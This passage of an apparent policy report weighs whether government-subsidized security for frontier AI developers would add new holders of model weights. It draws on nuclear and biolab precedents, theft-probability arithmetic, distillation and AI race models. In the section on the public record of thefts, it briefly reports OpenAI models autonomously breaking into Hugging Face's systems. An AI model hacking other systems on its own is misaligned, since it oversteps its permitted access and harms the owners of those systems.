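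Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked a narrower question, whether countries that run or build power reactors go on to seek weapons. Twenty-eight countries with such programs never sought weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen countries sought weapons after 1954, and only five of them had started an energy program first. Argentina was the only one with a power reactor already running, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

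In Miller's raw figures for 1954 to 2000, a country with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons program in any given year, against 0.20% for other countries. But these rates reflect about four starts in the first group and eleven in the second, so a single doubtful case matters a lot. Iran is one, because its reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began.

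Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, and could build weapons more easily for that reason alone. Miller fitted nine statistical models, some of which controlled for such differences. Energy programs went with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven models, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. In one of the other two models, which controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of seeking weapons were 40% higher for countries with energy programs, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller concedes that the tests have limited statistical power because weapons programs are rare. The results therefore count against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

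Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Training and research cooperation may spread the skills needed for a weapons program, while a finished power station may do little more to tempt a country to start one.

Miller gives two reasons why it might add so little. Reactors attract inspectors and spies, which makes a secret weapons program beside them easier to detect. They also make the owner dependent on foreign suppliers. Thirty-one countries ran nuclear energy programs when Miller wrote, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so sanctions could do real damage. Governments deliberately created much of this leverage. In 1978, the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear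 facilities before it would export to them. On this view, conditions made the aid safer, and a government that subsidizes AI security could attach conditions too.

Conditions bind only the countries that accept them. Israel, North Korea and, after 1981, Iraq all pursued nuclear weapons largely in secret, without an energy program that outsiders could monitor.

### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

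When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine alone had roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil, more than Britain, France and China combined. The US Congress had just passed a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The program became known as Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who sponsored the law.

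The money paid for secure rail cars and armored blankets for moving warheads, containers for bomb material, and the dismantling of missiles, silos and bombers. In a related effort, the US Energy Department installed fences, radiation detectors and accounting systems at sites that held plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee. A science center in Moscow paid former weapons researchers to do civilian work so they would have less reason to sell their skills abroad.

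Kazakhstan sent its last warheads to Russia in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus followed in 1996, leaving Russia as the only one of the four states that still had strategic weapons on its territory. No state acquired nuclear weapons to qualify for the help. Doing so would have made little sense, because fences and rail cars are worth very little compared with the cost of an arsenal.

American money was probably not the main reason for the fall. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so the other three governments could not readily use the weapons they held. In return for giving them up, they got security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Ukraine also got fuel for its reactors. The program made disarmament cheaper and safer once these governments had chosen it. Critics in Congress objected that Russia could spend what it saved on modernizing its own forces. Free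 AI security would have a similar side effect. The help also depended on the consent of the country that held the weapons, and in 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form.

### Protecting holders and creating them

The laboratory program and Nunn-Lugar both paid for containment, but they ended with very different numbers of holders. Russia would have had warheads without American money, whereas most of the universities that received building grants would probably not have had a new high-containment laboratory without them. CDC officials told GAO that Level 4 laboratories are so expensive to build that nobody would build one unless they planned to work with the pathogens that require it. Funding such a laboratory therefore also adds a holder of those pathogens.

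A useful test for any subsidy, then, is whether the recipient would hold the dangerous technology anyway. Protecting OpenAI's or Anthropic's unpublished weights adds no new weight holder, because both companies already keep such weights, whereas free security for a startup that could not otherwise reach the frontier adds one. Although the developers with weak protection discussed earlier are also small and new, they would train frontier models with or without a subsidy, so helping them secures weights that would exist anyway.

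A program that begins by protecting existing holders can still encourage new ones if it has no end date. If a government promises to protect anyone who reaches the frontier, investors can count on that protection when deciding whether to back a newcomer, so the promise subsidizes future holders. Offering help only to those who hold frontier weights on a fixed date would avoid this but would favor incumbents, a problem the eligibility rules would need to address. Existing holders can also expand. Registered institutions roughly doubled their number of laboratories in four years, and an AI company with free security might likewise keep more models at more sites.

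### How far the comparison holds for AI

In the biological and civilian nuclear programs, governments paid for the activity as well as its protection. Agencies funded anthrax research and the secure laboratories that housed it, and nuclear suppliers provided reactors along with safeguards. A subsidy for AI security alone would not fund the activity, so it would do less to attract newcomers. Intelligence warnings, staff vetting and mock attacks are closer to the fences and detectors that Nunn-Lugar money bought. Hosted secure compute for training is closer to a new university laboratory, because the state would supply both the means to make something dangerous and a safe place to keep it, so the laboratory figures are a reason for caution mainly about hosted compute.

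Ownership also differs. States held the nuclear weapons, and in 2008 commercial companies ran only 73 of the 1,362 registered Level 3 laboratories. Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies that expect to earn large sums. Many would enter without a subsidy, so public money would explain less of their growth than it did for the laboratories. But companies respond quickly to a change in costs, while a government that wants a bomb also weighs prestige and survival. Companies can also be sold or go bankrupt, and their model weights could then pass to an owner that the state never meant to protect.

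A government also has more power over its own companies than nuclear suppliers had over foreign states. It can require security by law, with or without a subsidy, so it has less need of the leverage Miller describes. That leverage would matter more if the state extended its help to developers in allied countries. The failure to count American laboratories, however, happened entirely under domestic law. In Britain, a laboratory needed the regulator's consent or a license before starting work on animal or genetically modified pathogens, so the authorities at least knew who was starting. Even so, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England in 2007.

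The largest difference is that a thief can copy model weights without changing the original, so an inventory won't reveal the theft as it could for a warhead. Pathogens are also harder to track than warheads because a thief can take a trace and grow more, and GAO considered complete inventory control of them impossible with the technology of the time. But a defender can log every attempt to read a weight file and limit how fast it leaves, while a thief can carry a vial of spores out in a pocket. A model also becomes less valuable as better ones appear, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years.

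Because AI model weights can be copied, it is also harder to reduce the number of holders than it was with warheads. Ukraine sent its warheads away by train, and once the last train had left, everyone could agree that it had none. An AI developer that gave up its weights would have to delete every copy, including backups and anything an employee had taken home, and outsiders could not easily confirm that it had.

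## More holders of frontier weights and the chance of theft

A thief who copies one developer's weights has a working model, however well the other developers guard theirs. Suppose that each of *n* holders has the same chance *p* of having its weights stolen in a given year, and that a theft from one holder doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A subsidy that brings in new holders therefore raises this chance unless it also improves protection enough to offset them.

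The market entry model described earlier gave five developers when training was cheap and developers paid for their own security, and seven when the state paid. When training was expensive, it gave three whoever paid. The table combines these counts with invented chances of theft.

| Holders | Yearly chance of theft from each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 20% | 79% |
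| 7 | 14.7% | 67% |
| 7 | 10% | 52% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |

If five holders each face a 20% risk of theft, adding two more lowers the chance of at least one theft only if the risk to each of the seven falls below about 14.7%. Halving the risk to 10% is more than enough. If the subsidy brings in nobody, the same halving cuts the chance of at least one theft among three holders from 49% to 27%. While security stays voluntary, seven developers enter the cheap-training market with or without help, so a subsidy that halves their risk lowers that chance from 79% to 52%.

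These are yearly figures. Over three years, if each holder has a 10% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft is 89% with seven holders and 61% with three. But a theft does the most harm while the model is still near the frontier.

If a single state is the thief, the chance of at least one theft is the right measure, because a second, similar model is worth much less to it than the first. If the thieves are separate groups that don't share, the average number of thefts matters more. That average is *n* × *p*, or one a year for five holders with a 20% annual chance of theft each and 0.7 a year for seven at 10%.

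### Thieves who choose their target

The formula applies when thieves attack every holder with equal force. A spy agency that can mount only one serious operation a year would more likely target the weakest holder. The next table assumes six established holders, each with a 5% risk of theft, and a newcomer whose risk is 40% without subsidized security and 10% with it.

| Field | Thieves attack everyone | One thief attacks the weakest |
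|---|---|---|
| Six established holders | 26% | 5% |
| With an unprotected newcomer | 56% | 40% |
| With a protected newcomer | 34% | 10% |

If the newcomer would enter the field without the subsidy, protecting it is the best use of the money. Halving the risk at all six established holders instead would leave the totals at 48% and 40%. If the newcomer exists only because of the subsidy, the comparison is with the top row, and even a well-protected newcomer raises the total risk of theft.

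An agency might also spread a fixed budget over several targets. Suppose each extra dollar spent on attacking a holder cuts that holder's chance of keeping its weights by the same proportion. The chance that all of them keep their weights then depends on the agency's total budget, not on the number of holders. On this assumption, newcomers add risk only if they are easier to steal from or if they lead the agency to spend more.

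Having more holders of frontier weights probably makes theft more likely. A leading state can pay for several large operations at once, and more than one state is interested in stealing weights. Thieves can also probe every holder with little effort and then concentrate on whichever one has a weakness, so more holders give them more chances to find one.

Newcomers are also exposed for a while before anyone thinks to protect them. Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, described how fast a startup can become strategically important. Washington has no systematic way of noticing when that happens, while Chinese intelligence is looking for these companies. In the example above, a newcomer that waits six months for protection has about a 23% chance of having its weights stolen in that time, which is higher than its risk over two years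 with protection.

### Number of developers and size of developers

Each new developer adds a security system that could fail, but existing developers can also create more ways in for thieves by adding staff and buildings. When Forethought asked whether merging all Western projects into one would make theft harder, it concluded that a merged project would have fewer security systems to defend but, if large enough, might still have more ways in than several small projects.

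Suppose, hypothetically, that each separate security system gives a thief a 10% chance of success, and that every 100 employees add an independent 3% chance. With three developers of 100 employees each, the chance of at least one theft is 33%. Merging them into one project with the same 300 employees lowers it to 18%, but if that project grows to 1,000 employees, the chance rises to 34%.

A merger doesn't by itself create 700 jobs. With the same total resources, one project has less to defend than three, if only because its staff have to check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. But a government that merges its projects in order to beat China would probably also add money and staff. Whether the single project is safer then depends on how much it grows, which can only be guessed at because it depends on politics.

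If a subsidy encourages entry, the new developers add to the risk of theft. In the example, going from three developers to five raises the combined risk from 33% to 46% if the newcomers hire all their staff from existing developers, so that five companies share the same 300 employees. If the newcomers bring in 100 new employees each, the risk rises to 49%. Most of the increase comes from the two extra security systems, though new employees would account for more of it if the risk per employee were higher.

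Adding companies affects the security of know-how differently from that of weights. RAND listed 44 ways to get at a developer's methods and made compartmentalization, meaning that each person learns only what their own work requires, the central principle for protecting them. A single company can add staff while letting only a few people know a complete method. Rival companies can't share those few people, so each needs its own. They also hire from one another. RAND's higher levels of protection would restrict travel, remote work and communication, and a startup competing for researchers would find those restrictions hard to impose.

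Forethought also thought that a single large project might provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before its defenses were ready. Early theft may not be so bad, because a model stolen before AI can do much research or damage is worth less, and the thief's copy goes out of date. But strong security may not be ready by the time models become dangerous, with or without a merger, and an intelligence agency that starts early has longer to recruit insiders.

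The effect of having more holders also depends on who the thief is. Good security deters a criminal gang or a small state more than it deters China, which has more skill and stronger reasons to try, though it still makes theft harder for China. If state-grade security cuts a gang's chance of success against each holder to 1%, the combined risk is about 7% with seven holders and 3% with three, a difference few people would worry about. Against a top-priority operation by a leading state, the risk per holder may stay at 10% or more even with the best protection. At 10%, the gap between three and seven holders is about 25 percentage points. The argument against wider entry is therefore strongest for theft by leading states, where the protection works least well.

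### When one failure exposes everyone

A government could cut the number of separate security systems by hosting developers in a shared facility, but a single breach could then expose all their models. Suppose that seven developers move into one site, each keeping a 10% yearly risk of theft, and that there is also a 5% yearly chance that a thief gets control of the site itself and copies everything. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises only from 52% to about 55% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁷). But the chance that all seven lose their weights in the same year rises from one in ten million to at least one in twenty.

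The harm depends on how much the models differ. If they are similar, a thief who has the best one gains little from the other six beyond their developers' methods. A saboteur gains much more, because one operation could damage the whole field.

The risk of sharing a facility has to be weighed against the security it adds. If the facility cuts each developer's own risk from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one theft falls to 34%, even with the 5% chance of a common failure. The site would still reduce that chance if the probability of a common failure were as high as 31%. However, a site that held every American frontier model would attract the heavier attacks that Forethought expected against a single project, so 5% may be optimistic. Separate sealed enclaves for each tenant, as in the draft standard for Level 5, would help, but the tenants would still share guards, power and a landlord.

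Developers at separate sites still share weak points. Feith gives the example of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that is central to the manufacture of AI servers and has a large, longstanding presence in mainland China. A flaw planted in a common supplier's equipment could reach several developers at once. State services can create the same problem, because if one government office vets the staff of every developer, a spy in that office can approve other spies at all of them.

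If several holders share the same security flaw, thefts cluster. For the same *p*, the chance of at least one theft is then lower than the formula gives, and the chance of several is higher.

### What a trailing developer's weights are worth

A theft does harm only to the extent that the thief gets a better model than those already available. Anyone can download open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, and the best of these are not far behind the frontier.

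*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

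Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average at four months for early 2026. In April, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The lag seems to be longer for hacking, a particular worry for governments, than for general ability. Britain's AI safety institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October.

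The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train toward tests they have seen, which would explain at least part of the difference. Public tests may therefore understate the lag.

If a subsidized newcomer's best model is two months behind the leader's, it is about one month ahead of the best open model by Raschka's measure, so a thief would gain about a month. If the newcomer is four months behind, a thief could already download an open model at least as good, and would gain only the newcomer's methods. If each of seven holders has a 10% risk of theft but only three are ahead of the open models, the chance of a theft that gives anyone a more capable model is 27%, compared with 52% for any theft.

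A model's lead over open models also affects which holder a thief would pick. Suppose the leader has an unreleased model six months ahead of the open ones and a 10% risk of theft, while a newcomer's model is one month ahead with a 40% risk. The thief's expected gain is 0.6 months from attacking the leader and 0.4 months from attacking the newcomer, so the leader is still the more attractive target despite its better security.

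Theft from newcomers can still do harm. The newcomers that justify a subsidy on competition grounds are those that can challenge the leaders at the frontier, and their weights are worth stealing. These lags also compare only released models, and, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An unpublished model's lead over the best open one is therefore longer than the published lags, and outsiders don't know by how much. Level 5 security is mainly for these unpublished models.

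### Copying through a model's answers

Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation, without access to its weights. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused several Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies consider distillation the core of those companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found in a joint November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

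These are accusations by one government against companies in a rival country. Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have separately told Congress that they detected such activity from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that AI companies commonly distill other systems for legitimate purposes, and that the American developers also face lawsuits over the material they trained on.

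A subsidy for guarding weights does nothing to prevent distillation, which uses the access that a developer sells to its customers. More developers might make distillation easier. The agencies say that the Chinese companies try to extract the best features of each American model, so every newcomer with a distinctive model gives them another to learn from. The companies also spread their requests over many providers to avoid notice. The agencies recommend that providers compare what they see, which will be harder to organize among ten providers than among three. But a model that stays on an isolated Level 5 network has no outside customers whose accounts a rival could use.

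A distilled model is only a partial copy of the original. In an April memo that ASIS International quotes, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those no one has thought to test.

Blocking distillation would make weights more valuable to steal. If the American findings are right and the agencies' countermeasures work, open models will fall further behind. A trailing developer's weights that aren't worth stealing today could then put a thief several months ahead of open models. Spies who can no longer distill models would also have more reason to steal weights. A government that cracks down on distillation therefore has more reason to protect the weights of smaller developers.

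### The public record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The clearest proven case of theft from a leading American developer involved know-how, and limiting bandwidth on a weight server would not have stopped it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Feith, Ding stole more than 2,000 confidential pages about AI while secretly starting a company in China.

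Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes the warnings that the House Intelligence Committee heard on July 21, 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence program like the one for quantum technology. The witnesses described what China wants and what it has done in other industries, and Defense One reported no example of stolen weights.

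Some intruders may be AI models. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that, also in July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own. OpenAI said it expected such attacks to become more common as models with hacking skills spread. If OpenAI is right, the risk will rise for every holder at once, and fastest for those with the weakest defenses.

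In the autumn, a security startup got into Anthropic's business systems, and the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Anthropic said the intrusion did not expose model weights, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

The absence of confirmed thefts puts only a loose limit on *p*. If five developers held frontier weights throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, the record covers 15 holder-years. If each developer had a 20% yearly chance of a theft that later became public, the chance of no such theft would have been 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only rates above about 18%. But some thefts may stay hidden, because copying leaves the original in place, victims may keep quiet, and a spy agency has no reason to announce a success. If only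 half of all thefts come to light, the limit doubles to about 36%, and both the 10% and the 20% in the examples are compatible with the record. Models were also worth less to a thief in those three years than they are now.

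## How the number of developers affects the speed and safety of development

A new frontier developer may also give every established developer another reason to hurry, which may make the field more dangerous even if nobody steals anything. This counts against a security subsidy only if the subsidy brings in new developers. In most formal models of the race, more developers mean more danger, but the reasons differ between models, and some apply poorly to a small newcomer that starts behind.

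### The gap between first and second place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later ones start from. In the model, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a developer down, so the one with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a developer, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

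When developers know each other's skill, the second developer's incentive to overtake determines the leader's level of care. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill over the second developer, and let *s* be the leader's level of care. The second developer can overtake by taking slightly less care than *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second developer gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most care the leader can take and keep the lead.

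Adding developers usually narrows the skill gap between the best and the second best. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, this gap averages the maximum divided by *n* + 1 for *n* developers. With a maximum of 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two developers, 75% with three and 83% with five. With a maximum of 4, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, and the chances fall to 23%, 32% and 45%. These results fit the general conclusion of *Racing to the precipice* that extra developers and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill.

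The model is a weak guide to subsidies because it draws every newcomer's skill from the same range as everyone else's. A small developer that needs public help to enter will probably start behind. If it stays behind the second developer, Δ doesn't change, and the leader can be as careful as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that developers take more risks the more they know about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualified this result in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, which models states competing for a dangerous military technology. A state that learns its rival's capabilities may discover that one of them is far ahead, which lowers the risk, or that they are nearly level, which raises it. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

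### A fixed pool of resources and the critical market size

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

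The model also has a critical market size, the number of companies above which the risk is so great that building AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does it. Companies keep racing even then because, as Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Companies may race to build AGI even when all of them would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and a catastrophe costs every company 300. Building AGI is then worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 25%. If four companies race and competition pushes the risk to 30%, building AGI is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A company that dropped out, lowering the risk to 28%, would expect to lose 0.28 × 300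 = 84. If it stays in with a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose 0.3 × 300 − 0.25 × 0.7 × 100 = 72.5, so each company does better by staying in.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. The risk can fall when that number is below the critical size, because companies can spend more on both speed and safety, but it rises when the number is above it. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would still be a subsidy, but nearly the opposite of one meant to widen the field.

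A new public project that puts safety before speed could still improve the outcome in some cases, partly because private companies would respond by being more careful. A new developer's priorities can therefore matter as much as its effect on the number of developers. But a private startup that takes a security subsidy has not committed to putting safety first, and its investors presumably want it to win.

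The result on fragmentation depends on the assumption that companies share a fixed pool of resources. This assumption fits advanced chips better than money, because the supply of chips can grow only so fast. But a new company could bring in chips that would otherwise have been used for something else, in which case the pool would grow with the number of companies.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who choose when to deploy a dangerous technology. It finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which players rush to deploy even though the expected value is negative. A catastrophe would harm a player equally whoever caused it, so the harm largely cancels out when the player compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. Greater danger therefore does little to deter anyone. As the potential harm grows, players deploy further ahead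 of the time that would be best for society.

### What a month of delay is worth to a developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race between developers with a model of the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

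Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. Hazard adds up over time, so 1% a month for a year gives a total hazard of 0.12, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prospects of all of them.

A developer will accept one more month of delay only if such a month, taken by every developer, would cut the total hazard by at least

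*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of developers. The discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25%, is how much value a payoff loses for each month it is late. *κ* (kappa) measures how much arriving early helps. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. *π* is the share of the industry's future value that goes to whoever wins the lead. The rest is what each company is worth even if it loses.

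The formula comes from balancing one developer's gains and losses from moving faster. Arriving a month sooner is worth *r* because the money comes earlier, plus *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because the developer is more likely to win. The loss comes from the extra hazard, but each developer accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's total, so speeding up on its own adds only that fraction. Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle.

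A month of delay reduces the hazard more when developers are moving fast, because they have had little time to learn about safety. Developers speed up until a month of delay would reduce the hazard by just enough to make delaying worthwhile to them, so they race faster when they require a larger reduction.

| Field | Hurdle, per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
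|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, a common rule limits every developer's speed to the pace that is best for the developers as a group. They then take the whole hazard into account, and none can gain a lead by hurrying. The race with four developers is already at its maximum speed, because safety research takes the other 5% of the computing, so adding a fifth developer doesn't change the result.

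These are scenario numbers, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing on capability research. The second row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the rows for two and four developers follow from it. If the probability for three racing developers is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points.

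The results are also as sensitive to *κ* as to the number of developers. If an early arrival helped half as much, three developers would spend 8% of their computing on capability research and face a 49% risk, a lower risk than two developers face in the table. Nobody has measured how decisive an early arrival will be in the AI market. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then leads three developers to settle on 50%.

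### Whether a newcomer divides the danger or adds to it

The rise in the hurdle comes almost entirely from the assumption, in Gan's main version, that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. Each newcomer therefore takes over part of the existing hazard, and the other developers count less of it. A developer's own gain from arriving a month sooner hardly depends on the number of rivals. With Gan's figures, it is 2.5% with two developers, 2.75% with three and about 2.7% with four. But each developer weighs this gain against half of the industry's hazard when there are two developers, and against only a quarter when there are four.

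That assumption isolates the effect of rivalry, but it doesn't describe a real newcomer well, because a real newcomer trains its own models and can lose control of them. Gan also tried a version in which every developer adds the same fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle then changes little, from 7.5% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. In this version, a fourth developer would slow the others slightly.

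Total risk still rises as developers are added in every case that Gan calculated, up to five developers, because there are more places where a catastrophe can start. If a fourth developer joined and nobody changed speed, the cumulative hazard would grow by a third, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. The small slowdown offsets only part of this increase.

In the first version, the newcomer is harmful because it makes everyone hurry, however careful it is. In the second, the harm comes mainly from the newcomer's own models, so its safety practices matter a great deal, and a government could address them when it decides whom to help.

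Gan also models developers as equals, but subsidized newcomers would start behind. Gan's formula for the chance of winning can include a laggard, and it gives one more weight than Armstrong and colleagues do. A developer one year behind two tied leaders still has about a 17% chance of the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. The laggard would therefore give the leaders some reason to hurry.

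### What happens if developers share their findings

Gan found another way to end the race, though it is hard to reconcile with any plan for keeping models secret. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead or gain by hurrying. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models and increase everyone's hazard, so each would take into account the full danger of its own work. The developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone having to enforce it.

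Real publication falls well short of this. Developers publish late, which gives them a head start until they do. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones by Raschka's measure, and with Gan's *κ* a three-month lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.25. Developers would also keep some research private, which restores the reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could read the published findings too, which isn't included in the model.

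Gan assumes that somebody wins a large prize even when no developer has any secrets. Investors may doubt this, so a company that expects to publish everything could find it hard to raise money for training.

Sharing only among domestic developers would avoid some of these problems, but Gan points out that it would require limiting foreign access. Strong security would then support open exchange, with several developers pooling findings under shared protection. No frontier developer has proposed pooling its best methods this way, and, as with a shared facility, one breach would expose every participant.

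### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

A developer that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a rule for everybody. In Gan's scenario with three developers, if one cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule holding all three to that level would bring the risk down to 6%. The lone developer therefore achieves 27% of the reduction under the common rule, and gives up most of its chance of the prize. Milder restraint has similar results. If one developer goes down to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

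Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a more hopeful model, in which a company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why some companies ask for regulation, because a rule for the whole industry relieves the pressure to keep up.

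In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on the number of developers, *N*. Rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company keeps when it loses, and they have more reason to speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan sets the prize at three times what a loser keeps. A small slowdown therefore leads the other developer to slow down when there are two, has no marginal effect when there are three, and gives rivals more reason to speed up when there are four. This is one of the better arguments against having many developers, because it concerns the voluntary restraint that companies are already promising.

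A rule that holds every developer to the same pace has its own problems. The slow pace in the table would delay powerful AI by more than four years, which few governments would accept. If the rule could delay it by at most 12 months, the best common pace would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Developers would also still have a reason to cheat, because one that speeds up in secret improves its odds. Competition law also restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves.

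In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to internal controls, a team that checks them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so it is not a common rule in this sense. In Gan's model, it leaves the race as fast as before, although it might lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. If every developer put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the racing developers would put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety effort.

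### When two rivals hold each other back

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government.

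In one model, two developers can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable developer's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. A developer's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

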